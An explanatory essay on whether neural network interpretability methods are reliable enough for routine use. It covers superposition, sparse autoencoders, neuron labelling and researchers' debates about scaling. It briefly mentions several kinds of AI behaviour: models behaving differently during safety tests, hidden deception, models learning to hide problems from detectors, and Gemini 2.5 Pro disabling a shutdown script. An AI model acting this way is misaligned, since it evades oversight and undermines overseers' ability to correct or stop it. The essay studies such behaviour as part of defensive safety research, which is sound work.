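# Are neural network interpretability methods reliable enough for routine use at scale?

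## What would make an interpretability method ready for routine use?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network computes internally. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and a training procedure sets the constants in them, called weights or parameters. Engineers design the procedure, but nobody decides what the finished network does at each step. Mechanistic interpretability examines these computations in the most detail. Researchers record the numbers inside the network, change some of them and watch what happens to the output. They can do this to any part of a network at any moment, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

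The practical reason to want interpretability methods is that testing a model's outputs misses some problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of mechanistic work, describes several. Two models can give identical answers by different computations, one of which fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also detect a safety test and behave differently during it. A method that read the computation itself could in principle catch both problems. To be ready for routine use, it would have to run on every new model, or on all of a model's traffic, by a standard procedure with known error rates and a known cost, which is a much higher standard than a successful demonstration on chosen examples.

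### From text to activations

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In a large model the list runs to thousands of entries. It then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In a standard layer two components write to it, one after the other:

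*stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output*

Attention moves information between positions in the text. In "The capital of France is", an attention head computes a list of numbers called a query at the last position and compares it with a key computed at each position so far. Better matches get larger weights, and the head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of information from those positions. This can bring information about "France" to the position of "is". A layer has many heads working in parallel.

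The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It stretches the stream into a much longer list, applies a simple function to each entry, and shrinks the result back:

*MLP output = W₂ · f(W₁h + b₁) + b₂*

Here h is the stream at one position, the W's and b's are learned constants, and f is the simple function. The original transformer used ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

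All the intermediate numbers a model computes are activations. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and it has one activation per token position. In a transformer, a neuron is usually one entry in the long list of numbers inside an MLP. Anyone with the model's weights can record all of these activations exactly, but it is harder to work out what they mean.

### Why neurons are hard to read

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's processing, that the network represents internally, such as the text being in French or the current word naming a city. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern of proportions across many activations. They measure how strongly the feature is present by multiplying the activations by the pattern entry by entry and adding up the results (the dot product).

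Researchers define "feature" loosely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and used one they admitted was slightly circular, that a feature is any property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Barez and colleagues define it as a structure in the activations that predicts a concept and affects the related behaviour when altered.

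Interpreting a network by labeling its neurons one at a time sometimes works in vision models, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seemed to be rare in large language models. Many neurons in these models were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several seemingly unrelated things, so no single label fit.

The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network can therefore store many more features if their directions overlap slightly.

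The drawback appears in a tiny network with two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for each feature is the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction.

| Features present | Activations | Readings for A, B, C | Readings after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
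| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the other two features read −0.5 although neither is there. This is interference, and a ReLU removes it in this case. When A and B are both present, each reads at half strength. When all three are present, the activations are the same as when none are, so no later processing can distinguish the two cases from those activations. Storing three features in two neurons therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If each is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 3 inputs in 10,000. The individual neurons are still hard to interpret, because the first responds to all three features and the second goes up for B and down for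 C.

Small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of artificial features x into a shorter list, h = Wx, and then reconstruct x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Representing another feature lowers the training error, but the interference it causes raises it. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never reduces the error overall. With the ReLU, negative interference adds no error when only one feature is present, so whether the network stores extra features depends on sparsity, the share of inputs on which a feature is absent. A network with five features and two dimensions stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

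"Toy Models of Superposition" also showed that networks can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. Its networks had to compute the absolute value of 100 features with 40 neurons, which would take two neurons per feature without superposition. At high sparsity, every neuron became highly polysemantic.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. This complicates safety work, because a dangerous tendency that appears once in a million conversations is both rare and safety-critical, and nothing in particular about training would give it a clean direction.

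Direct reading came to look hopeless partly because nobody knows how many features a large model has or which way they point. Even a basic check, such as comparing a new activation with activations from known cases of manipulation, can mislead when unrelated features overlap.

The superposition theory may still be wrong, or at least too pessimistic. Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear what would generalise from their toy models to real networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and point to work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute the theory's practical conclusion in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders,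 the auxiliary networks that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

### Three uses, with rising demands

How much of this a method has to overcome depends on what people want it for.

The least demanding use is flagging a known property, such as a user asking for help with a weapon. Developers know what to look for and can collect examples of it, and they need only an accurate flag, not an explanation. At scale, though, even a low error rate can produce too many false alarms. Suppose a detector checks a million messages a day, ten of them harmful, and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. Its operators would get about 10,000 false alarms a day and at most ten real ones.

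Diagnosing an observed behaviour requires finding its cause. For example, if a medical chatbot drops its correct advice as soon as the patient objects, engineers want to know which internal step is responsible so that they can repair it. Correlation isn't enough to show this. Barez and colleagues note that if a detector picks up signs of deceptive reasoning, researchers still have to intervene on the model to find out whether the alarm was false, and then investigate further to learn why the model deceives. Engineers diagnosing an observed behaviour can at least check each proposed cause against it.

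Assuring that a dangerous property is absent is much harder. Researchers have no example to start from, and a search that finds nothing rules out only what it covered. Output tests can show that a capability is present but never that it is missing. Elhage and colleagues saw listing *all* of a model's features as a promising route. Someone with the full list could make claims about every feature, including that certain kinds of circuit (sets of connected internal components claimed to produce a given behaviour) do not exist.

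Examining only part of a model cannot establish that a circuit is absent. In a hypothetical case from a survey by Barez and colleagues, analysts examine 30% of a model's computations and report that they found no deception circuit, but the circuit is in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues recommend limiting the claim to what was searched, for example by reporting that no such circuit was found among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. That claim is honest but much weaker than the assurance someone deciding whether to release a model would want.

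### Six tests of readiness

Researchers often judge an explanation by whether it seems plausible. As a remedy, Barez and colleagues propose scoring each method on five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Routine use calls for a slightly different list of six tests. It keeps completeness and stability. Attribution faithfulness and causal validity both concern whether an explanation matches the model's computation, so they can count as one test. Human interpretability matters here mostly through the decisions it improves, which a comparison with simpler methods can measure. Transfer and cost, which the survey treats mainly as risks and limitations, become separate tests.

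Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. The standard check is ablation, which means removing or replacing the component named in the explanation and measuring what changes. If ablation reduces a model's refusal rate from 90% to 9%, the component's necessity score is 1 − 9/90, or 0.9. Researchers can also replace everything *except* the named component and measure how much of the behaviour survives. They should test unrelated behaviours too, because some components are so central that removing them breaks everything.

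An explanation should also be stable, meaning that it stays much the same when the method is repeated. Researchers test this by running the method again from a different random starting point, or by rewording the prompts without changing their meaning. If two runs on the same model find different features, some of what they found reflects the method more than the model.

Completeness is the share of the behaviour that the explanation covers. For methods that rebuild a layer's activations, a common way to score it is to replace the real activations with the rebuilt ones and measure the model's prediction error. Say the error is 2.0 normally, 6.0 with the layer knocked out and 2.4 with the rebuilt activations. The method has then recovered (6.0 − 2.4)/(6.0 − 2.0), or 90%, of what the layer contributes. The unexplained 10% may not matter for diagnosing a problem, but it matters more for claiming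 that a problem is absent, because the problem could be in that 10%.

A method transfers if it works on inputs and models other than those researchers used to build it. Barez and colleagues describe a steering vector (a set of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) that reduces toxic output on a curated benchmark but may fail on new slang or in another language. The vector would then stop working without producing an error message.

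A method should also improve on a black-box baseline, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs. If a tester can find the same fault by asking the model well-chosen questions, examining its internals adds work but little benefit. Barez and colleagues count missing baselines among the field's persistent problems. They suggest judging explanations by how much more often people correctly predict the model's behaviour with the explanation than without it, a measure that needs no theory.

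An interpretability method takes work to prepare for each new model, and then more work for each input. A method that needs weeks of preparation might suit a model released yearly but be useless for one that changes every few days. Checking a method also takes work. Barez and colleagues warn that scoring one on all five of their dimensions could be impractical in large studies, partly because experiments with human readers are slow.

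The pass mark for an interpretability method has to depend on its intended use, because there is no natural one. The survey acknowledges that its thresholds may lack theoretical grounding, that other metrics might serve as well, and that scores depend on the task, so a method that excels at factual recall may do badly on reasoning. Flagging depends on how well the method transfers, how it compares with the baseline and what it costs, and a poor explanation is acceptable as long as the error rates hold. Diagnosis requires a faithful explanation. Assurance that something is absent requires all of these plus nearly full completeness.

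A method can also do very well on one test and fail another, as the two-neuron network above shows. Suppose somebody explains that network by its neurons alone. Two numbers describe every activation exactly, so the reconstruction is perfect, is the same on every run, and takes no extra computation. Suppose they then label the second neuron "B detector", because it rises when B appears, and test the label by intervening. Raising the neuron by 1 raises the reading for B by 0.87, but it also lowers the reading for C by 0.87, so the label is wrong and the explanation is unfaithful despite its perfect reconstruction and stability. Barez and colleagues warn that this can happen in real models, where a method can closely reproduce a layer's activations through a different computation from the one the model uses.

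### Obstacles that money removes

A method may fall short because of an engineering obstacle or a scientific one. An engineering obstacle means that the procedure works and that more computing power or staff would extend it to larger models, while a scientific obstacle means that nobody knows what would solve the problem. The results of past spending increases help distinguish the two. If the shortfall shrank at a steady rate as spending rose, the budget was probably the constraint. If it didn't shrink, or if nobody can measure it, more money would mostly fund further attempts to find a solution.

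Running a working method on a bigger model is largely an engineering problem, but making its explanations complete is at least partly a scientific one. Translating a network into concepts people understand always loses information. Barez and colleagues point out that it is hard to estimate how much, because the comparison would require understanding the computation that researchers are trying to explain. They also leave open whether such explanations have an objective right answer.

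Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed an account of the algorithm that small networks learn when trained on group operations, a well-defined kind of abstract algebra. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that this account was incomplete and offered another. Wu and colleagues (2025) then showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader one. A lack of computing power is very unlikely to explain these gaps, since the networks were so small and the mathematics of the task was fully known.

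Superposition is harder to classify as a practical or a fundamental obstacle. Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways to deal with it: train models that do not have it, find the overlapping directions after training, or combine the two. In their toy models, a penalty on activations during training removed superposition but increased the error. They believed that any of the three approaches could work if the model did not need to be competitive, but that all three looked very difficult for modern language models. Four years later, Barez and colleagues describe the limitations of mechanistic analysis in general as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. If they are right, superposition too may be a matter of accepting a trade-off, but Elhage and colleagues could not say how large that trade-off would be for a large model, or whether anyone would accept it.

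## Who says the remaining work is mainly scaling, and who disagrees?

The view that interpretability mostly needs engineering goes back to October 2023, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper on finding features with a sparse autoencoder. In the company's summary of the paper, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, the researchers wrote that for the first time they felt "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science".

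They had split the activations of one 512-neuron layer in a small transformer into more than 4,000 features. Separate features responded to DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. A human judge scored features and neurons without knowing which were which, and found the features much easier to interpret. A language model also wrote a short description of each feature, and another model used the description to predict when the feature would be active. These predictions were more accurate for features than for neurons. Turning a feature up by hand changed the model's output in predictable ways, and different models learned largely the same features.

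Superposition had been the main obstacle, so these results justified some optimism, but they came from a very small model. The researchers could also choose how many features to split the layer into. Anthropic presented this choice as a way to get a coarser or finer view, but that leaves open which number, if any, matches the concepts the model uses. And the famous sentence was only about the *next* obstacle, so scientific problems could still follow.

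### Second thoughts at Anthropic

By May 2024 Anthropic had applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model several orders of magnitude larger, and found tens of millions of features. In *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), the company predicted that engineering would be "one of the major bottlenecks" to progress. This was a recruiting post for a team of 18, so Anthropic had a reason to stress the need for engineers, but the examples were real. Training a sparse autoencoder requires activations in random order, and the team had 100 terabytes of them to shuffle for its 2023 paper. Under its first scheme every job read the entire dataset, which took hours and later days. The engineers solved this by shuffling the data in several passes, each of which broke it into smaller piles, which shows that skilled staff can remove this sort of obstacle.

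A month later Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and a pioneer of the field, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that he saw five more hurdles to understanding networks mechanistically. He was hopeful about them, partly because researchers could work on them in parallel, but less sure about rare features. The team had used a sparse autoencoder with 13 million features to find features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood contained at least a hundred such places, which suggested that Claude had at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found.

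He compared these missing features to dark matter. Without significant breakthroughs, he wrote, it might be effectively impossible to find features rarer than some level. Finding them depended on making the method orders of magnitude more efficient, which he thought possible but very uncertain. So nine months after the engineering claim, one of the field's founders thought a bigger budget might not be enough to find the missing features.

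### Amodei's 2027 target

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI", meaning a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, within 5 to 10 years. That would be between 2030 and 2035, so the 2027 goal looks ambitious even by his own forecast, although the two outcomes are not quite the same. He considered the work urgent because he expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027.

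Amodei acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would put the share found at about 3%. Researchers had identified only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected there were millions. He also acknowledged a gap between abstract theory and practical value. The low share of features found could be a reason to scale up, though the rest will be harder to find if Olah was right about rare features.

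Anthropic also had a commercial interest in interpretability. Amodei wrote that the company would try to use it to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations for decisions. He added that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups, and he urged competitors who disliked the prospect of such an advantage to invest more in the field.

The evidence on where the 2027 target stands is indirect. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, does not mention it. A related goal, now in the roadmap's archive of *Previous goals*, was to use interpretability in checks of new models by 1 October 2026 in a way that produces "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". That is much less demanding than detecting most problems, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts of the goal. One worry was that the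 techniques might take too long to apply to a new model before its release.

On 19 October 2026 Anthropic retired the whole goal, saying it wanted to reflect on which goals were most effective for alignment. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, included interpretability evidence. Anthropic did not say in the update whether this evidence revealed anything that behavioural tests had missed. It also gave no detection rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how close it is to reliably detecting most problems.

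### Is a large model too complicated to explain?

A month after Amodei's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) rejected the whole programme in an AI Frontiers article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They point out that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind fills perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so explaining the model means compressing it about a billion times. If so short an explanation could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. An explanation can keep the main patterns only by dropping unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

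The argument is strong against any brief summary of a whole model. It is weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, because much of the model may store facts that the explanation does not need. It is still strong when the goal is to show that a danger is absent, because the cases an explanation leaves out are the ones that matter.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months in 2023 looking for the components behind one task in a model with 70 billion parameters. The components they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from a decade of work as "roughly nonexistent" and recommend putting fewer resources into it. Some of their examples are poor evidence about current methods for language models because they concern older tools for image classifiers. Hendrycks,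 who directs the Center for AI Safety, also promotes a rival approach, representation engineering, which measures and alters patterns across many neurons without first working out the mechanism behind them.

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, replied to objections of this kind in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025). He observed that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. He accepted that current approaches might fail, but took this as a reason to look for better ones. He also listed cases where studying networks had helped improve them, such as the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated patterns), which led to better designs for another type of language model.

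That year Eric Ho of Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, made a similar argument in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. He based it on researchers' unrestricted access to a network's internals, and added that models seem to organise what they learn in ways people can recognise. For example, Goodfire could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Ho also argued that the methods can use more computing power as it becomes available, because they can run without human labels, and that language models can do much of the tedious sorting. He thought the field had barely started, guessing that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full-time.

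Goodfire is arguing for more resources, and it would benefit if people believed the argument. But Ho also wrote that the field needed breakthroughs in understanding how models arrange their representations, how attention works and how representations connect to computations. He acknowledged that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can ultimately be explained.

Ho and Potts drew different lessons from an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering to its users. OpenAI's testers had felt before the release that something was off, and Ho argued that good interpretability tools might have helped them find the cause. Potts noted that, as far as the public knew, interpretability had played no part in discovering or fixing the problem. He wrote that he still had no safety success story to point to. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on massive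 adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment. This concession carries weight because Potts works in the field and wrote the piece for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised.

### The pragmatic turn

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, studied the weights of a small network and worked out how it performed modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). He once hoped researchers might take this kind of understanding very far, but in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he said the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out".

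Nanda thinks models are hard to explain fully because many small influences affect each answer. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, a model looks up the fact, but it may also lean towards "basketball" because it has seen the word "Jordan" or because basketball is a common sport. It also has to take into account that the conversation is in English. A complete explanation would include all of these influences. Nanda also expects researchers to obtain only a noisy, partial approximation of the list of a model's concepts. He therefore sees no realistic prospect of understanding a model well enough to rule out hidden deception.

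Nanda did not want the field to shrink. He told 80,000 Hours that he had moved from seeing a low chance of an incredibly big deal to a high chance of a "medium big deal". He also did not think any other method could guarantee that a model was honest. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, an essay from the same year, he proposed using interpretability as one of several safeguards.

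In December 2025 his team adopted this outlook as its research strategy, dropping near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in favour of what it called pragmatic interpretability. A typical project starts from a safety problem and picks a "proxy task", a measurable task on current models that stands in for the problem. The researchers then try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't use the model's internals.

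One reason was that newer models had begun to show worrying behaviours that researchers had previously only predicted, so there was more to investigate. The team was also disappointed with sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 improving them, judging progress largely by how closely they reproduced a model's activations. But nobody knew how small the error needed to be, or what reducing it would make possible. The team learned more from practical tasks, and sparse autoencoders did poorly on several of them.

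Without examining any activations, researchers found why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The behaviour looked like self-preservation, but after reading the model's written reasoning, they concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

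The team did not rule out that ambitious work could succeed with more time, and its members disagreed about how much of it the field should do. The team denied changing direction to prove itself useful to Google, though a group inside a company that releases models has an obvious use for methods that work now.

### Gao's defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, answered the same month with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself and not his team. He compared testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, and the combined picture can mislead, whereas a proper debugger exposes many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argued that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning when models change, so deeper knowledge should last longer.

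Gao thought the field could measure its progress towards full understanding. In one strict test, researchers write explanations of when each feature is active, use them to simulate the activations, and replace the model's real activations with the simulated ones. If the explanations are right, the model should perform as well as before. He said that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests he and his colleagues can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He saw this as plenty of room to improve. It also means that there is no upward trend yet on the field's strictest measures that more spending could extend.

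Results on the weaker tests have improved. A well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads to account for one simple behaviour, and it left the MLPs unexplained. Gao reported that his team could now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (single entries in a head's lists of numbers). The comparison is less direct because these circuits came from new models that the team had trained to be easier to interpret. He did not expect the method to scale to the most advanced models. A more realistic aim was an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which could teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

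One commenter on the essay doubted that the goal was attainable, because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any human mind can hold. The commenter argued that to answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Another commenter defended the goal because simple warning signals may stop working. If developers train a model to stop setting off a detector, the model may learn to hide the problem, and a deeper understanding might be harder to evade. Gao conceded that full understanding might be impossible, but thought the potential benefit was large enough to justify trying.

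### What they disagree about

None of the optimists in 2025 went as far as Anthropic's 2023 statement. Amodei came closest, but he acknowledged a gap between theory and practical use, and Ho called for scientific breakthroughs. The optimists agree with the sceptics that important scientific work remains, but they disagree about how much of it must be done before the methods can be used in practice.

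Researchers disagree about whether they know which units to break a network into. The engineering claim depends on their knowing this, because a larger budget helps most when people know what they are collecting. Nanda expects only approximations to the right units. Gao's team partly avoids the problem by training new models with simpler parts. The 2023 claim rested on the move away from neurons, but Arora and colleagues report that neurons can do as well as sparse autoencoder features.

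They also disagree about whether partial understanding is enough. Amodei's target of detecting "most" problems and Nanda's plan to combine several imperfect safeguards both depend on it being enough. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that the part not yet understood contains the dangerous exceptions, and Gao worries that shallow methods will stop working as models change. Much of this disagreement comes from whether the aim is to flag a known danger or rule out a hidden one.

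They also judge success differently. Anthropic's evidence in 2023 was that people and language models could interpret the features. DeepMind's team asks whether a method helps with a practical task and whether something simpler would have done as well. Gao wants explanations that can replace the computation. The same sparse autoencoder could produce thousands of readable features, do worse than a simpler method on a practical task and score zero on Gao's strictest test.

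## Can individual neurons be read reliably?

Neurons are the most convenient units to break a network into, because researchers don't have to train a second network to find them. Working out what each neuron responds to is hard. Even a mid-sized language model has about a million neurons, too many for people to label, so since 2023 researchers have used other language models to write the labels.

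### How a language model describes a neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Much later work follows the same steps:

1. Run a large body of text through the network and collect the passages on which the neuron activates most.
2. Show these passages to a language model, with the neuron's activation at each token, and ask it for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
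3. Give a language model the description without the activations, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some passages.
4. Score the description by how well the predictions match the real activations.

The usual score is a correlation, which *NeuronScope* (2026) computes on passages held back from the first two steps:

*score = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)*

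Here pᵢ is the predicted activation at token i, aᵢ is the real one, and p̄ and ā are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they have no linear relation to it. Squaring the score gives the share of the neuron's variation that the predictions account for, so at a score of 0.7 they account for about half.

OpenAI, in a summary with the same title, released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the model, but few were good. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, wrote three years later in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of the neurons, or roughly 5,200, were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Some of the difficulty came from the tools, since GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and scores rose when a more capable model wrote them or when GPT-4 revised them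 after thinking of counterexamples. But scores also rose when OpenAI trained models with a different activation function (the simple function inside the MLP), so some of the difficulty came from the network itself.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to OpenAI's descriptions. The first checked whether a neuron activated on all the text that referred to the concept in its description, and only on that text. The second intervened on the neuron to check whether it affected how the model handled the concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on how the model handled those concepts.

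### The cat and car neuron

Cammarata now thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. In his essay, published at Goodfire on 15 October 2026 and revised on 30 October, he returns to the most famous polysemantic neuron, which responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The neuron is in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model from 2014. A 2020 paper he co-wrote presented it as a textbook case of a neuron mixing unrelated things.

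When Cammarata looked at the images again, he saw a V shape in both the cats and the cars. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata first wrote that this was a V-shape neuron and *not* a cat and car neuron. His more modest revision, according to HeadTopics, is that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and the V is the feature they have in common. That would explain why cats and cars share a neuron, but someone who sees it activate still can't tell which of them is in the picture.

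Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. He argues that as a neuron develops during training, it grows offshoots the way a branch grows smaller branches. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would put unrelated things in the same neuron because they rarely occur together. Under recursive generalization, the things in a neuron are related, so researchers can learn from the grouping and study the network without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle it.

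His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. He and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. When he added later improvements in network design, without changing the model's size or training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that even the smallest were readable, though their neurons should have been the most mixed if a shortage of neurons caused the mixing. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

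These experiments concern one image model, and Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an even older image model, and found that explanations built on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those built on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet lacks the newer design features that Cammarata credits, so both findings could be right.

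Readable neurons would not disprove superposition in general. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post, distinguishes polysemanticity, which concerns how many things a neuron responds to, from superposition, which concerns how many features a network stores. For example, the residual stream could carry thousands of overlapping features between layers whose neurons are easy to read.

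### 1.7%, 70% and 90%

Cammarata also audited two language models. He estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. He estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, had one main function and about 7% had two related functions. He did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) uses "pole" to mean one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has a positive pole and a negative pole. The distinction matters in recent models because their neurons multiply two numbers, and the product can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when the product is positive and subtracts it when the product is negative. Neuron activations in GPT-2 XL barely go below zero, so its neurons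 effectively have only one pole.

| Result | Network | Unit | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | The project's most generous measure of a description |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Pole | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

The blogger thezvi pointed out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, and warned against reading the table as three years of progress. Counting poles instead of neurons is enough to change the result. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons would have one job at each pole. Each of those neurons would still have two jobs in all unless its poles did related things.

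The two GPT-2 XL results are closer to a fair comparison because they describe the same network. Its neurons have not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a looser standard or both. Random error in a sample of 500 is only about four percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the rise. But the two tests measured different things. The 2023 test was whether a description scored well enough on the project's measure, while the 2026 test was how many main meanings the neuron had. A neuron with a single meaning can fail the 2023 test if the description is badly worded, or if the neuron's activation varies in ways the description doesn't cover. Scoring the new descriptions by the old method would show how much of the increase came from better tools.

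Cammarata acknowledges how much the percentages depend on judgement. They shift with the cut-off for weak activations and with what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. His tool also reported unrelated functions for it, but often the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it only used the preceding text. When he examined some small sets more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He did not think a single score was very important and kept one partly because early reviewers wanted a rough number. The 90% is best read as an experienced researcher's estimate, with no measured error rate.

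### Would a broad enough label fit any neuron?

In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata argues that researchers should still treat a neuron with two or three meanings as a single unit whose meanings belong together. This makes it easier to count a neuron as interpretable. Almost any two concepts can be linked through a few intermediate steps, so someone who has already seen what a neuron responds to can usually find an explanation that connects the examples. The label is useful only if it also predicts how the neuron will respond to examples nobody has looked at yet.

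Suppose a neuron activates on 2 of 10 passages, and a vague label for it fits 8 of the 10, including those 2. The label's recall is 100% because it covers every activation, but its correlation with the neuron is only 0.25 because it also fits 6 passages that don't activate the neuron. A label that fit only the 2 activating passages would have a correlation of 1.

Many evaluations would have missed this fault. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that several earlier studies showed human raters only the inputs that activated a neuron most and asked how well the description matched them. This measures only recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that researchers had not agreed on a score and that papers often used different ones without a theoretical reason.

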